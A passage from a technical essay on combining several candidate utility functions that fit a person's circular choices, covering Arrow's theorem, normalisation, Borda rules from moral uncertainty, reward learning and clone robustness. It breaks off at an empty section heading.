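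The harder problem is that no record of choices could refute the theory. Green and Hojman prove that almost any voting rule of a broad class can produce any pattern of choices, given a suitable mixture of preferences. The main requirement on the rule is that an option never loses because some preference ranks it higher than before. They suggest that this flexibility may be a strength, since experiments with three options have found every logically possible pattern. But since choices can't settle whether people have such voters inside them, a vote among the candidates has to be defended as a way of making decisions.

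### What remains of Arrow's theorem

The simplest method is a majority vote on each pair of options. ABC and CAB rank A above B, ABC and BCA rank B above C, and BCA and CAB rank C above A. Each vote is two to one, and the result is the circular record again. Nicolas de Condorcet described this pattern, now known as Condorcet's paradox, in 1785.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions on a rule that turns several voters' orderings into one:

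- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of coherent orderings.
- Ordering: its result is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result ranks x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

With two or more voters and three or more options, no rule satisfies all five.

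The example gives a short proof of a similar result. Suppose a rule treats all candidates alike and all options alike, and also satisfies independence. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so the rule must give the same verdict on all three pairs. The only verdict that avoids a circle is a tie. A⁻, which is A with a small fee attached, also beats B by two to one, so it must tie with B too. By transitivity, A and A⁻ then tie with each other. But every candidate ranks A above A⁻, so the rule violates weak Pareto.

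Arrow had groups of people in mind, and some of his conditions lose their point when the voters are rival descriptions of one person. A dictator is unfair to the other voters, but u2 and u3 have no interests of their own, so following u1 does not wrong them. Picking the dictator is still a problem, because the candidates change with the record and do not persist as voters do from one election to the next. A rule that always follows the first candidate on the list would in practice follow something like alphabetical order.

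Universal domain is also stronger than the system needs, because some combinations of orderings can't tie for best fit. Suppose we measure fit by counting the answers an ordering reverses, and ABC and CBA tie for best. Every answer contradicts exactly one of the two, so each reverses half of the answers. No ordering reverses fewer, so any other ordering and its opposite must each reverse at least half. Together they reverse each answer once, so both reverse exactly half. All six orderings are therefore candidates, which means ABC and CBA can't be the only two.

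Majority voting works well for some records. If the record contains only "A over B", the candidates are CAB, ACB and ABC, and majority voting produces the coherent ordering ACB. Theorists have found several conditions that guarantee a coherent ordering. One of the weakest is that, of any three options, at least one never comes first, never comes second or never comes last. The circular record doesn't meet this condition, because A, B and C each come first, second and last in different candidates.

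Weak Pareto remains hard to give up. The usual exception is for people who agree only because they hold different beliefs, such as two men who both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The candidates differ in what they value, and the system can use the same probabilities for all of them, so this exception doesn't apply. Giving up completeness would lead back to the unanimity relation, which leaves A, B and C unranked.

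Independence is therefore the easiest condition to drop. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, is one of many economists who think Arrow should never have imposed it, and blames the influence of logical positivism for its inclusion. Rules without it can be open to strategic voting, which is one reason to keep it. The candidates can't vote strategically, but the people who supply the answers and options may try to steer the result.

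Without independence, many voting rules are available, and they often disagree. Baldiga and Green give an example with three options in which 49% of voters hold the ordering ABC, 48% hold CBA and 3% hold BCA. Kemeny's rule, which minimises pairwise disagreements with the voters, selects BCA, because majorities prefer B to both other options and C to A. Under that ordering, B is chosen when all three options are on the menu, although only 3% of voters rank it first. Baldiga and Green would instead select the ordering whose choice from a random menu is most likely to match a random voter's choice. If all menus of two or three options are equally likely, their rule selects ABC.

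### Adding up utilities

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only orderings. The candidates in the example also have utilities, so the system can give each candidate i a weight w_i and choose the option with the highest weighted sum:

total for x = Σ w_i × u_i(x)

Adding up the candidates' weighted utilities satisfies weak Pareto if the weights are positive, because an option that every candidate ranks above another gets a higher total. Ranking gambles by their totals also gives a coherent preference. If every weight is 1, options A, B and C tie at 1.5, and D gets 1.2.

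The result of adding up utilities depends on their units. The zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary, so doubling every number in u1 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it changes the totals.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original u1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Doubled u1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A now wins, although we have learned nothing new about the person. The choice of zero doesn't affect the result, since adding a constant to u1 raises every total by the same amount. The method does require a way to compare differences, such as the gap between A and B under u1 with the gap between B and C under u2.

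Doubling the weight of u1 has the same effect as doubling its unit, so the weights mean little until the candidates are on a common scale. Even then, the choice of weights needs a justification. In an election, each person normally gets one vote. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty weight each theory by the probability that it is correct. Doing the same with the candidates assumes that one of them is the right description of the person, which is disputed. Green and Hojman treat a weight as the strength of a motive. Neither the probabilities nor the strengths can be inferred from the circular record. Equal weights are a natural default because all three candidates fit the record equally well, but the record doesn't establish them either.

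### Putting the candidates on a common scale

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines ways to make the units comparable. Its authors write about moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for candidates. Range normalisation gives every candidate the same distance between its best and worst options, usually by setting them at 1 and 0. Variance normalisation divides each utility function by its standard deviation:

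σ_i = √(average over options of (u_i(x) − mean of u_i)²)

After the division, every candidate's utilities have a variance of 1. In the example, all three candidates assign the same four numbers to the options, but in different orders, so every method of this kind scales them alike, and A, B and C still tie.

The two methods can give different answers when the candidates spread their utilities differently. In the paper's example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The absolutist theory classes almost every option as either permissible or forbidden, so lying falls at the bottom of its scale. Under range normalisation, lying is as bad by the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony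 are by the utilitarian one. Under this method, Sophie should not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation reduces this effect. A theory that puts most options near the two ends of its scale has a large standard deviation compared with its range, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks its scale more.

The paper also gives two formal arguments for variance normalisation, both based on the idea that theories with equal credence should have an equal say. The first treats each utility function as a point with one coordinate for each option, and measures its distance from the nearest function that gives every option the same number and so has no influence on the decision. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. Other measures of distance lead to other methods;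 for example, counting only the largest difference in any coordinate leads to range normalisation. The paper concedes that the straight-line distance is not obviously the right one.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how credence will be divided among the theories, and then add a tiny amount to one of them. This will sometimes change the decision, and the gain is how much better the new choice is according to that theory. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes the expected gain equal for all theories when the same scale is used to make the decision and to measure the gain. If we count only how often the decision changes, the argument supports a different method, which equalises the average difference between two options. The paper argues for variance normalisation because it is the only method both arguments support.

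One objection is that it makes no sense to be fair to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps it should have little influence. The paper argues in response that a theory with almost no credence but enormous numbers could otherwise control every decision. This response is stronger for the circular record, which contains no information about how strongly the person feels, so a large unit in u1 would reflect only how someone wrote down the numbers. If the record did include such information, for example that she would pay far more for A than for B, forcing the candidates onto equal scales could discard it.

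We might instead fix the scale by finding a comparison on which the candidates agree, but the result can depend heavily on which comparison we use. For example, suppose the candidates are average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which values total wellbeing. If we assume they agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism assigns much higher stakes to choices in a world of billions, so it determines almost every decision. If we assume they agree about worlds with an immense number of people, average utilitarianism determines almost every real decision.

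A designer must also decide whether to normalise separately for each decision. Suppose the system considers only A and B, and scores each candidate's preferred option 1 and the other 0. A gets 2 and B gets 1, which is the same as a majority vote. Across three such decisions, the system again prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper proves that every statistical method can produce circles when applied one decision at a time. It recommends a single scale based on all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how probable they were before the agent learned anything. This avoids the circles, but a designer would need to know a great deal about possible options. The paper accepts this difficulty because it aims to define the right decision rather than provide a practical procedure.

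### Variance and Nash voting in trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built these ideas into AI agents in early experiments. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem. A trolley was heading for X people, and an agent could step on a switch to divert it towards one bystander. Under the utilitarian theory, everyone harmed counted, while under the deontological theory, only harm that the agent caused counted. They varied X from 1 to 10, along with the credence in each theory.

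They compared two ways of combining the theories. In variance voting, the agent rates every action by the total value expected to follow under each theory, then normalises the variance of each theory's ratings, weights them by credence and adds them up. The variance is an average over the situations the agent encounters, so a theory can have more influence in situations where more is at stake. In Nash voting, each theory becomes a separate learning agent with a limited supply of votes to cast for or against actions. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can gain by changing only its own strategy.

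Variance voting responded sensibly to the stakes, diverting the trolley more often when more people were on the track. When there was only one decision to make, the number of people had no effect on the result of Nash voting, because each theory put its whole voting budget on the action it ranked highest and the theory with the higher credence always won. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with the same budget, the theories saved some votes, and the stakes had some effect.

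A second environment added a possible compromise. The agent could let the trolley hit X people, divert it towards two others, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Pushing the man was best under the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing was best under the deontological theory. Diverting the trolley was second best under both when X was above 2. With variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley when its credences in the two theories were similar, but with Nash voting it almost never did.

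But variance voting violated independence in a further test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory ever favoured it, yet adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The doomsday action raised the variance of the utilitarian ratings far more than that of the deontological ones, so normalising the ratings reduced utilitarianism's influence on the remaining choice. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting.

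The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose u1 values a terrible option E at −10, while u2 and u3 value it at −100. Range normalisation divides u1 by 11 and the others by 101. That gives u1 about nine times as much influence as either of the others over the choice between A, B and C, so A wins. Variance normalisation also selects A.

Removing options that every candidate rejects would solve this case. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favors doomsday would bring the option back, even if that theory had a tiny credence. A single scale based on all possible decisions would prevent the change from one menu to the next, but terrible options would still affect that scale.

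These experiments used very simple worlds, values that the researchers supplied, and one training run for each variant. They are good evidence about how the rules behave, but they can't show which behaviour is right. Ecoffet and Lehman expect the best rule to depend on the theories and the setting, and don't recommend one for every purpose.

### Choosing by lottery

The system could also draw a candidate at random and follow it. With equal weights, it would choose A, B and C with a probability of one third each. This is the fair lottery that has a utility of 0.5 and ranks above D under every candidate.

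Drawing a candidate at random can miss a good compromise. If D were worth 0.6 under every candidate, the system would still draw between A, B and C, although all three candidates would rank D above the draw. Ecoffet and Lehman give a starker case with two theories. One option is worth 99 out of 100 under both, but each theory has a different favourite, worth 100 under that theory and nothing under the other. A random draw between the theories always selects one of the favourites.

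The maximal lottery, another method from voting theory, can choose compromises. We compare two lotteries by drawing an option from each and asking a random candidate which it prefers. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats more than half the time, counting a tie as half a win. In the example, A, B and C each beat D by two to one and beat one another in a circle, so the only maximal lottery gives A, B and C equal chances. If D is worth 0.6, it beats each of the others by two to one, and the maximal lottery always selects D.

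But maximal lotteries use only rankings, so they can also choose badly. Suppose each candidate's middle option is worth 0.9 and D is worth 0.85. D still ranks third for every candidate, so the maximal lottery is again the even one. It is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or about 0.63, to each candidate, so every candidate would prefer D. Adding up the utilities selects D.

A lottery between people can be fair because everyone has a chance of winning. That reason doesn't apply to candidates, and the person herself receives only one outcome. If each candidate has a one-third probability of being right about her, choosing A outright has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as the lottery. The lottery's advantage is that its expected utility stays at 0.5 whatever those probabilities are, whereas A's could be anything from 0 to 1.

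Repeated draws can be dangerous. Suppose a candidate with a weight of 0.1% favours an action that all the others consider catastrophic. If the system makes a new draw for every decision, the chance that it takes this action at least once in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. Drawing once and keeping the result reduces the risk. However, as Ecoffet and Lehman note, many developers may deploy systems that make their own draws, and every later change to the weights may require a new one.

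### How to count the candidates

Equal weights require a list of candidates, and the list can be arbitrary. Suppose the system uses Borda scores, which award points by rank and which some philosophers recommend under moral uncertainty. With four options, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. A, B and C tie at 5, and D gets 3. Now suppose an analyst lists u1 twice, as two versions with the same ranking and almost the same utilities.

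| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate once | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| u1 twice | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

A wins because the analyst drew a finer distinction within u1 than within u2 or u3. Adding utilities has the same problem, since listing u1 twice is the same as doubling it. A random draw would pick A half the time.

Duplicates can also arise without any carelessness. Suppose the person with the circular record gives one more answer, choosing A over D. Six orderings now reverse only one answer. Three of them rank the other options ABC, because that order leaves three places for D below A. CAB leaves two places, and BCA leaves one. If the system counts orderings, the three possible repairs of the circle get weights of 3, 2 and 1. An answer about A and D has tripled the weight of ABC relative to BCA, only because ABC leaves more of D's position undecided.

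Ecoffet and Lehman encountered a version of this problem when they considered giving each theory a voting budget equal to its credence. If casting v votes uses v² of the budget, a theory with 40% of the credence can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and loses to a theory with 60%, which can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77. Splitting the first theory into two versions with 20% each lets them cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together, so they win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. Splitting a theory then leaves its total influence unchanged if its versions vote alike.

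The same approach works for candidates if the system fixes the weights before anyone divides the list further. It could give each repair of the circle one third of the weight, then split that third among the orderings that complete the repair. The weights would then depend on which answer a candidate rejects, which is a better basis than the number of places D could take. This still assumes that all three answers are equally likely to be mistaken.

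The system could also use Baldiga and Green's measure of conflict to find candidates that almost always choose the same option, and let them share a vote. The designer would have to decide how much disagreement makes two candidates distinct and which menus to use in measuring it.

Counting doesn't work for utility functions, because infinitely many fit the record. The middle option could have any utility between 0 and 1. If we treat all these values as equally likely, the average is 0.5, but if we treat all values of its square as equally likely, the average is about 0.67. Both assumptions spread the weight evenly, yet they can lead to different decisions when D's utility is between those two averages.

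Listing a candidate twice doesn't affect unanimity or maximin. However, these rules are more sensitive to which candidates are on the list, since adding a single far-fetched one can overturn their result.

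## Borda rules from the theory of moral uncertainty

Adding up utilities requires amounts that the circular record doesn't contain, so a designer has to supply them. Philosophers of moral uncertainty face the same difficulty, because some ethical theories rank options without implying how much better one is than another. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) proposes the Borda rule, a voting rule, for such theories. Developers who train reward models on pooled comparisons often apply the same rule unintentionally.

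### Theories that only rank options

MacAskill and colleagues would have a person add up an option's values under different moral theories, weighted by her credence in each, but this works only if the theories assign values on a common scale. They give Kant's ethics as an example of a theory that probably doesn't. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which of the two gaps is larger.

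Two alternatives are to follow the theory with the highest credence and to choose the option most likely to be best. MacAskill and colleagues use the case of a judge to reject both. She can convict a probably innocent man, order a retrial, or acquit him, in which case a crowd will riot.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
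| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontological theory | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

Both alternatives favour conviction, which two of the three theories rank last. A retrial is nearly as likely as conviction to be the best option and is certain to be at least second best.

The Borda rule takes account of the lower places too:

Borda score of x = Σ over theories of credence × (number of options ranked below x − number ranked above x)

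Subtracting the number of options ranked above x gives every theory the same total number of points, even if it ranks some options equally. If there are no ties, counting only the options below x produces the same order. With this simpler count and credences in percentage points, the retrial scores 134, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

The same count, applied to the three equally weighted candidates in the running example, produces the tie between A, B and C.

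| Candidate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (ABDC) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| u2 (BCDA) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| u3 (CADB) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

D comes last only because it ranks third under every candidate. Like the maximal lottery, Borda would still not select D if D were worth 0.85 and the middle option 0.9.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that Borda is the wrong rule when a theory specifies how much better one option is than another. In their example, one theory values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and another at 0, 90 and 100. Borda gives all three the same score, although the second option is close to the best under both theories. The rule is meant for cases where only rankings are available, such as the circular record.

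### The argument from changing credences

The argument for Borda has four premises:

1. When theories only rank options, the verdict should depend on those rankings and on the credences, and on nothing else.
2. The verdict should take account of each whole ranking, with a higher place always counting for more than a lower one.
3. Raising the credence of a theory should not make the verdict worse by that theory's own ranking.
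4. If, for every pair of options, either is as likely to be the better one, all the options should tie.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which MacAskill and colleagues call updating consistency. It applies when a theory and the verdict both rank x above y. If credence in that theory then rises, and credence in the others falls in proportion, the verdict must still rank x above y.

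This excludes every rule that selects the option that beats each of the others in a majority vote whenever one exists. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that all such rules sometimes fail the equivalent test for elections. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the failure with a commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, make no prior attack, or arm her soldiers heavily. She then hears a new argument for the last theory in the table.

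| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no attack, heavy arms |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, no attack |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, no attack, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no attack, heavy arms, hospital |
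| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no attack, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

The Simpson–Kramer method compares the options in pairs and picks the one whose worst defeat is smallest. Before the new argument, it picks heavy arms, which never loses by more than 4/16. Afterwards, heavy arms loses to the no-attack option by 8/20, while the factory never loses by more than 2/20, so the method picks the factory. Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism has gained credence, yet the method has moved to an option which that theory ranks lower. Borda moves from the hospital to heavy arms, which the theory ranks higher.

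Among commonly discussed voting rules, only scoring rules pass the test. These give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. The fourth premise, cancellation, then leaves only Borda, by a theorem Peyton Young proved in 1974.

Cancellation is easier to doubt than updating consistency. Suppose credence is split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, but a cautious person might prefer B because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people should be neutral about moral risk when theories assign numerical values to the options, so they should be neutral here too. Anyone who rejects neutrality in the numerical case has no reason to accept it here.

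### From moral theories to readings of one person

The same mathematics applies to rankings that don't come from moral theories. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, applies the framework to one decision-maker who is unsure of her future preferences and knows only how each possible preference would rank the options. He regards combining these rankings as a question about rational choice, not fairness between people. The system is in a similar position if one of its candidates describes the person correctly and it doesn't know which.

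Updating consistency carries over less well because credences change differently here. A philosopher's credence in one theory can rise slightly while the rest fall in proportion. The candidates, however, are given equal weight because they fit the record equally well, and a new answer usually eliminates some of them.

When the record contains only "A over B" and D is left aside, the candidates are ABC, ACB and CAB, and Borda gives A five points, C three and B one. If the person then adds that she prefers C to B, only ACB and CAB remain, and A and C tie with three points each. A has lost its lead even though ACB agrees with the new answer and ranks A first. Updating consistency allows this, because the weight of CAB also rose, from a third to a half. Majority voting also picks A at first and then ties A with C, so the example gives no reason to prefer Borda.

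The premise becomes plausible again if the system keeps a probability for each ordering instead of a list of the best-fitting ones. The person might read descriptions of all three candidate orderings and say that ABC sounds most like her. Switching to an option that ABC ranks lower would then be perverse.

The first premise is also less secure for a person than for a set of theories, because there may be more to know about her than a set of rankings. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that how we combine moral theories should depend on their content and the reasons behind them, as well as on how they value the options. He thinks a requirement to follow a rule is more plausible if the rule comes from views the person already holds. For the person choosing between boxes of ornaments, that would mean asking how much she cares about red, green and blue, and her answer could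 settle a choice that the three orderings leave open.

### What the points assume

The Borda rule assigns points to options by their place in a ranking, but the ranking doesn't determine how many points each place should get. Points of 3, 2, 1 and 0 respect the order of four options, and so do 10, 2, 1 and 0. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, describes assigning points as adding information that a purely ordinal theory doesn't contain. He gives little weight to the objection that the points are arbitrary, because Borda's equal steps are a natural choice and the rule has formal properties that other scoring rules lack.

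He puts more weight on Borda's sensitivity to options that nobody will choose. MacAskill and colleagues themselves give an example in which a manager has to hire one of three applicants.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | single mother, graduate, third applicant |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | graduate, third applicant, single mother |
| Consequentialism | 40% | third applicant, single mother, graduate |

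The third applicant wins with 110 points, ahead of the single mother with 100 and the graduate with 90. If the single mother withdraws, the graduate, who came last, beats the third applicant by 60 to 40 and gets the job, although nothing about either of them has changed.

Tarsney thinks such reversals make sense only if the points estimate hidden amounts of value. If a theory ranks many options between x and y, the gap in value between x and y is probably large, and removing some of those options removes evidence about its size. But if a theory only ranks options, there is no such gap to estimate.

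Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, accepts the connection and considers it an advantage of Borda's rule. He objects that Arrow's independence condition prevents a voting rule from taking into account how strongly people prefer one option to another. His weaker condition allows the collective ranking of x and y to depend on how many options each voter places between them. Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies both this condition and several other axioms that almost all familiar voting rules meet.

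This defence suits a human chooser quite well. Most people's preferences differ in strength, even when the record omits this, so a proxy for strength may be better than nothing. The quality of the proxy depends on where the options came from. If they are a fair sample of the possibilities, finding many options ranked between x and y is some evidence of a large gap in strength of preference. But an AI system that drafts its own list of options could put twenty between x and y merely by generating twenty similar plans, even if the gap is small.

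A system could avoid the hiring reversal by scoring every conceivable option at once instead of just the available ones. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer scoring only the available options, because nobody could work out how a real option ranks among all conceivable ones. But then the system's choices again form a circle when it faces the options in pairs, as they do when it normalises utilities separately for each decision.

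### A plan that every theory ranks as worse

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that Borda can go wrong over time even when each decision looks reasonable. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories. She is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which one. She will then choose between a bold option and a compromise, with the following values.

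| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bold option, if the argument favours the first theory | 5 | 1 |
| Bold option, if the argument favours the second theory | 1 | 5 |
| Compromise, in either case | 4 | 4 |

With two options, Borda follows the theory with more credence, so she chooses the bold option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, and her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the compromise would have been worth 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same. Both theories therefore rank her plan below always choosing the compromise, and she could have known this from the start. The result holds for any shift in credence of less than 25 percentage points.

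Gustafsson compares 3.4 and 4 on a single theory's scale, so he never compares units across the two theories. In the original case, the stakes oddly depend on which argument the agent hears. He also gives a revised version in which a separate chance event fixes the stakes. With the same shift in credence, Borda's plan is then worth 5.3 under both theories, compared with 6 for the alternative.

The objection only requires each theory to rank the two plans, so it works even if the theories don't assign numbers. These theories do assign numbers, and MacAskill and colleagues reserve Borda for theories that don't. But the variance method they recommend for theories with numbers makes the same choices here.

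The Borda rule does better if she uses it to score whole plans before hearing the argument. Always compromising then comes second of the four plans under both theories, which is enough to win. But she then has to stick to a decision she made on older evidence, and her choice depends on options she can no longer reach. Gustafsson finds both implausible. He suggests fixing an exchange rate between the theories and maximising expected value at that rate. He concedes that any rate would be arbitrary, but if she keeps to one rate, she will never follow a plan that every theory ranks below another.

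This problem matters in practice for an AI system that expects to learn more about the person. Suppose two candidates tie, and her next answer will favour the right one 60% of the time. If the system keeps only the orderings that fit best, it will drop the candidate her answer counts against and act as though the other were certain. With the values in the table, it would take the bold option each time and lose in the same way. Replacing Borda with another voting rule wouldn't help, because the error is treating a slight lead as certainty.

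### Near-duplicate options

A clone is a near-duplicate of an option that every candidate ranks next to the original. Let A′ be a slightly worse version of A, such as the same holiday with a smaller room, which every candidate ranks just below A. The candidates now rank five options:

- u1: A, A′, B, D, C
- u2: B, C, D, A, A′
- u3: C, A, A′, D, B

Each option scores one point for every option below it in each candidate ranking. A now scores 8, C 7, B 6, A′ 5 and D 4, so A wins what was a three-way tie. Adding A′ gives each of the other options one point for every candidate that ranks it above A′, so A gains three points, C gains two, and B and D gain one each. But adding a holiday with a smaller room provides no evidence about whether the person would rather have A or B.

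MacAskill and colleagues discuss clones that are exactly as good as the original option. In their example, someone can do nothing while a runaway train kills five people, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of the train. Given her credences, the Borda rule gives flicking the switch 50 points and doing nothing 40. If the switch can move either left or right, and each direction counts as a separate option, doing nothing wins by 60 points to 50.

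Their remedy is a measure, which gives each option a size. An option's score under a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. When the switch becomes two options, they share its size, and the switch wins again. The measure also keeps scores finite when there are infinitely many options, provided the sizes have a finite sum.

The table applies the remedy to the running example. An option's score is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it, summed over the three candidates. Each original option has size 1.

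| | A | A′ | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A′ appears | 1 | | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| A′ exactly as good as A, full size | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| A′ exactly as good as A, each half size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| A′ just below A, full size | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| A′ just below A, each half size | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Without the measure, adding an exact copy of A makes C the winner. Applying the measure restores the original tie. The measure only partly corrects for a slightly worse copy, A′. B and C return to their old scores, but A still leads because it defeats A′ under all three candidates and A′ has nonzero size. Making A′ smaller reduces the lead without removing it, and any lead breaks an exact tie.

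The measure also depends on whether A′ is part of an old option or a new option. Gustafsson raises this problem for the variance method, and it applies equally to Borda. Splitting the switch into left and right divides the size it already had. But if a second hotel opens and offers the same holiday, there is no obvious reason to assign the first hotel a smaller size. If A′ is given a full size of its own, the measure changes nothing.

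It is also unclear where the sizes should come from. Tarsney doubts that anyone can define them in a principled way without absurd practical results. One proposal is to use the probability a person would have given each option before learning anything about the world. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on those probabilities.

Another approach derives the sizes from the rankings. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls Borda "highly and implausibly sensitive" to clones and to options that everyone ranks below another. He suggests weighting each option by how often it comes first. In the example, A, B and C each come first once, while A′ and D never do, so defeating A′ adds nothing to A's score. A, B and C tie at 0, with A′ and D behind them at −1. This improves on the measure's result but doesn't fully remove the sensitivity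 to clones. If u1 alone ranked A′ just above A, A′ would take A's first place and its weight. A would still defeat A′ under the other two candidates, and would lead with a third of a point.

A rule based on majority votes can give the same result with or without the clone. The uncovered set, for example, excludes an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. A′ and D are excluded because of A, which leaves A, B and C. The original tie remains unbroken.

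### Borda counts in reward learning

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard reward learning ranks options by their Borda count when people's answers depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the training data, such as who is answering, or that person's mood or standard of judgement that day.

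The reason lies in how developers fit the rewards r(x) in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the data compare every pair equally often, and let W(x) be the sum of the shares of comparisons that x wins against each other option. At the rewards that make the data most probable, the model's predictions match these totals:

W(x) = Σ over y ≠ x of 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

If we add one half to each side, as though x also had an even contest with itself, the sum on the right runs over all the options. That sum is the same increasing function of r(x) for every x, so an option with a higher W must have a higher reward. W is a Borda count divided by the number of rankings.

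Suppose the person answers according to u1, u2 and u3 equally often. Then W is 5/3 for A, B and C, and 1 for D. The model gives A, B and C equal rewards, about 0.69 above D. Adding A′ to the data changes the rewards to 0.57 for A, 0.28 for C, 0 for B, −0.28 for A′ and −0.57 for D. A system trained towards high reward would then choose A every time, because the data happen to contain A′, a worse version of A.

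Pooling answers also loses the strength of preferences. If a person slightly prefers A in 60% of contexts and strongly prefers B in the rest, A gets the higher reward when only those two are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. In the running example, A's distribution would be wide and D's narrow, so developers could at least see that A's value depends on the context.

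Near-duplicates are hard to keep out of such data, since a language model often gives several almost identical responses to one prompt. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require a learning method to be robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the learned rewards. They prove that the standard method fails this test, and that an alternative which gives less weight to options with many close neighbours passes it.

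The weights play much the same role as MacAskill's measure. If each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two options' weights, the calculation above still holds, and the learned rewards follow the Borda score computed with those weights as the options' sizes. The half-size rows of the table therefore apply to reward learning too, including the one where A stays ahead of B and C.

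This is consistent with the robustness result. When two responses are almost identical, people usually choose between them almost at random, so A would beat A′ only slightly more than half the time and would gain very little. In the running example, A beats A′ every time, however small the difference. The result is therefore reassuring for noisy human answers, but less reassuring for a system that works out exact candidate orderings and then adds up their points.

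Reweighting also needs a way to tell which options are similar. Two medical answers may differ only by the word "not" and have opposite consequences, while two differently worded answers may recommend the same treatment. A measure based on wording would treat the first pair as clones and the second as separate options. A better measure would have to reflect which differences matter to the person, but the system is still learning that from her record.

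## Guarding against the worst candidate

Votes, weighted sums and Borda scores all let good results under two candidates make up for a bad result under the third. If the third candidate is the one that describes the person, she gets the bad result. A more cautious system would compare options by their worst cases. Maximin chooses the option whose value under the least favourable candidate is highest:

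choose x to maximise: min over i of u_i(x)

Minimax regret looks instead at an option's regret, its shortfall from a candidate's best option, and keeps the largest regret as small as possible:

choose x to minimise: max over i of [max over y of u_i(y) − u_i(x)]

| | A | B | C | D | Even lottery over A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under u1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value under u2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
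| Value under u3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Among the four single options, both rules choose D, which ranks last by weighted sum and by Borda score. If the system can hold a lottery, the even lottery beats D on both measures, and no other lottery does better. The three candidates' values for any option or lottery average at most 0.5, so at least one of those values is 0.5 or less.

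### Before and after the draw

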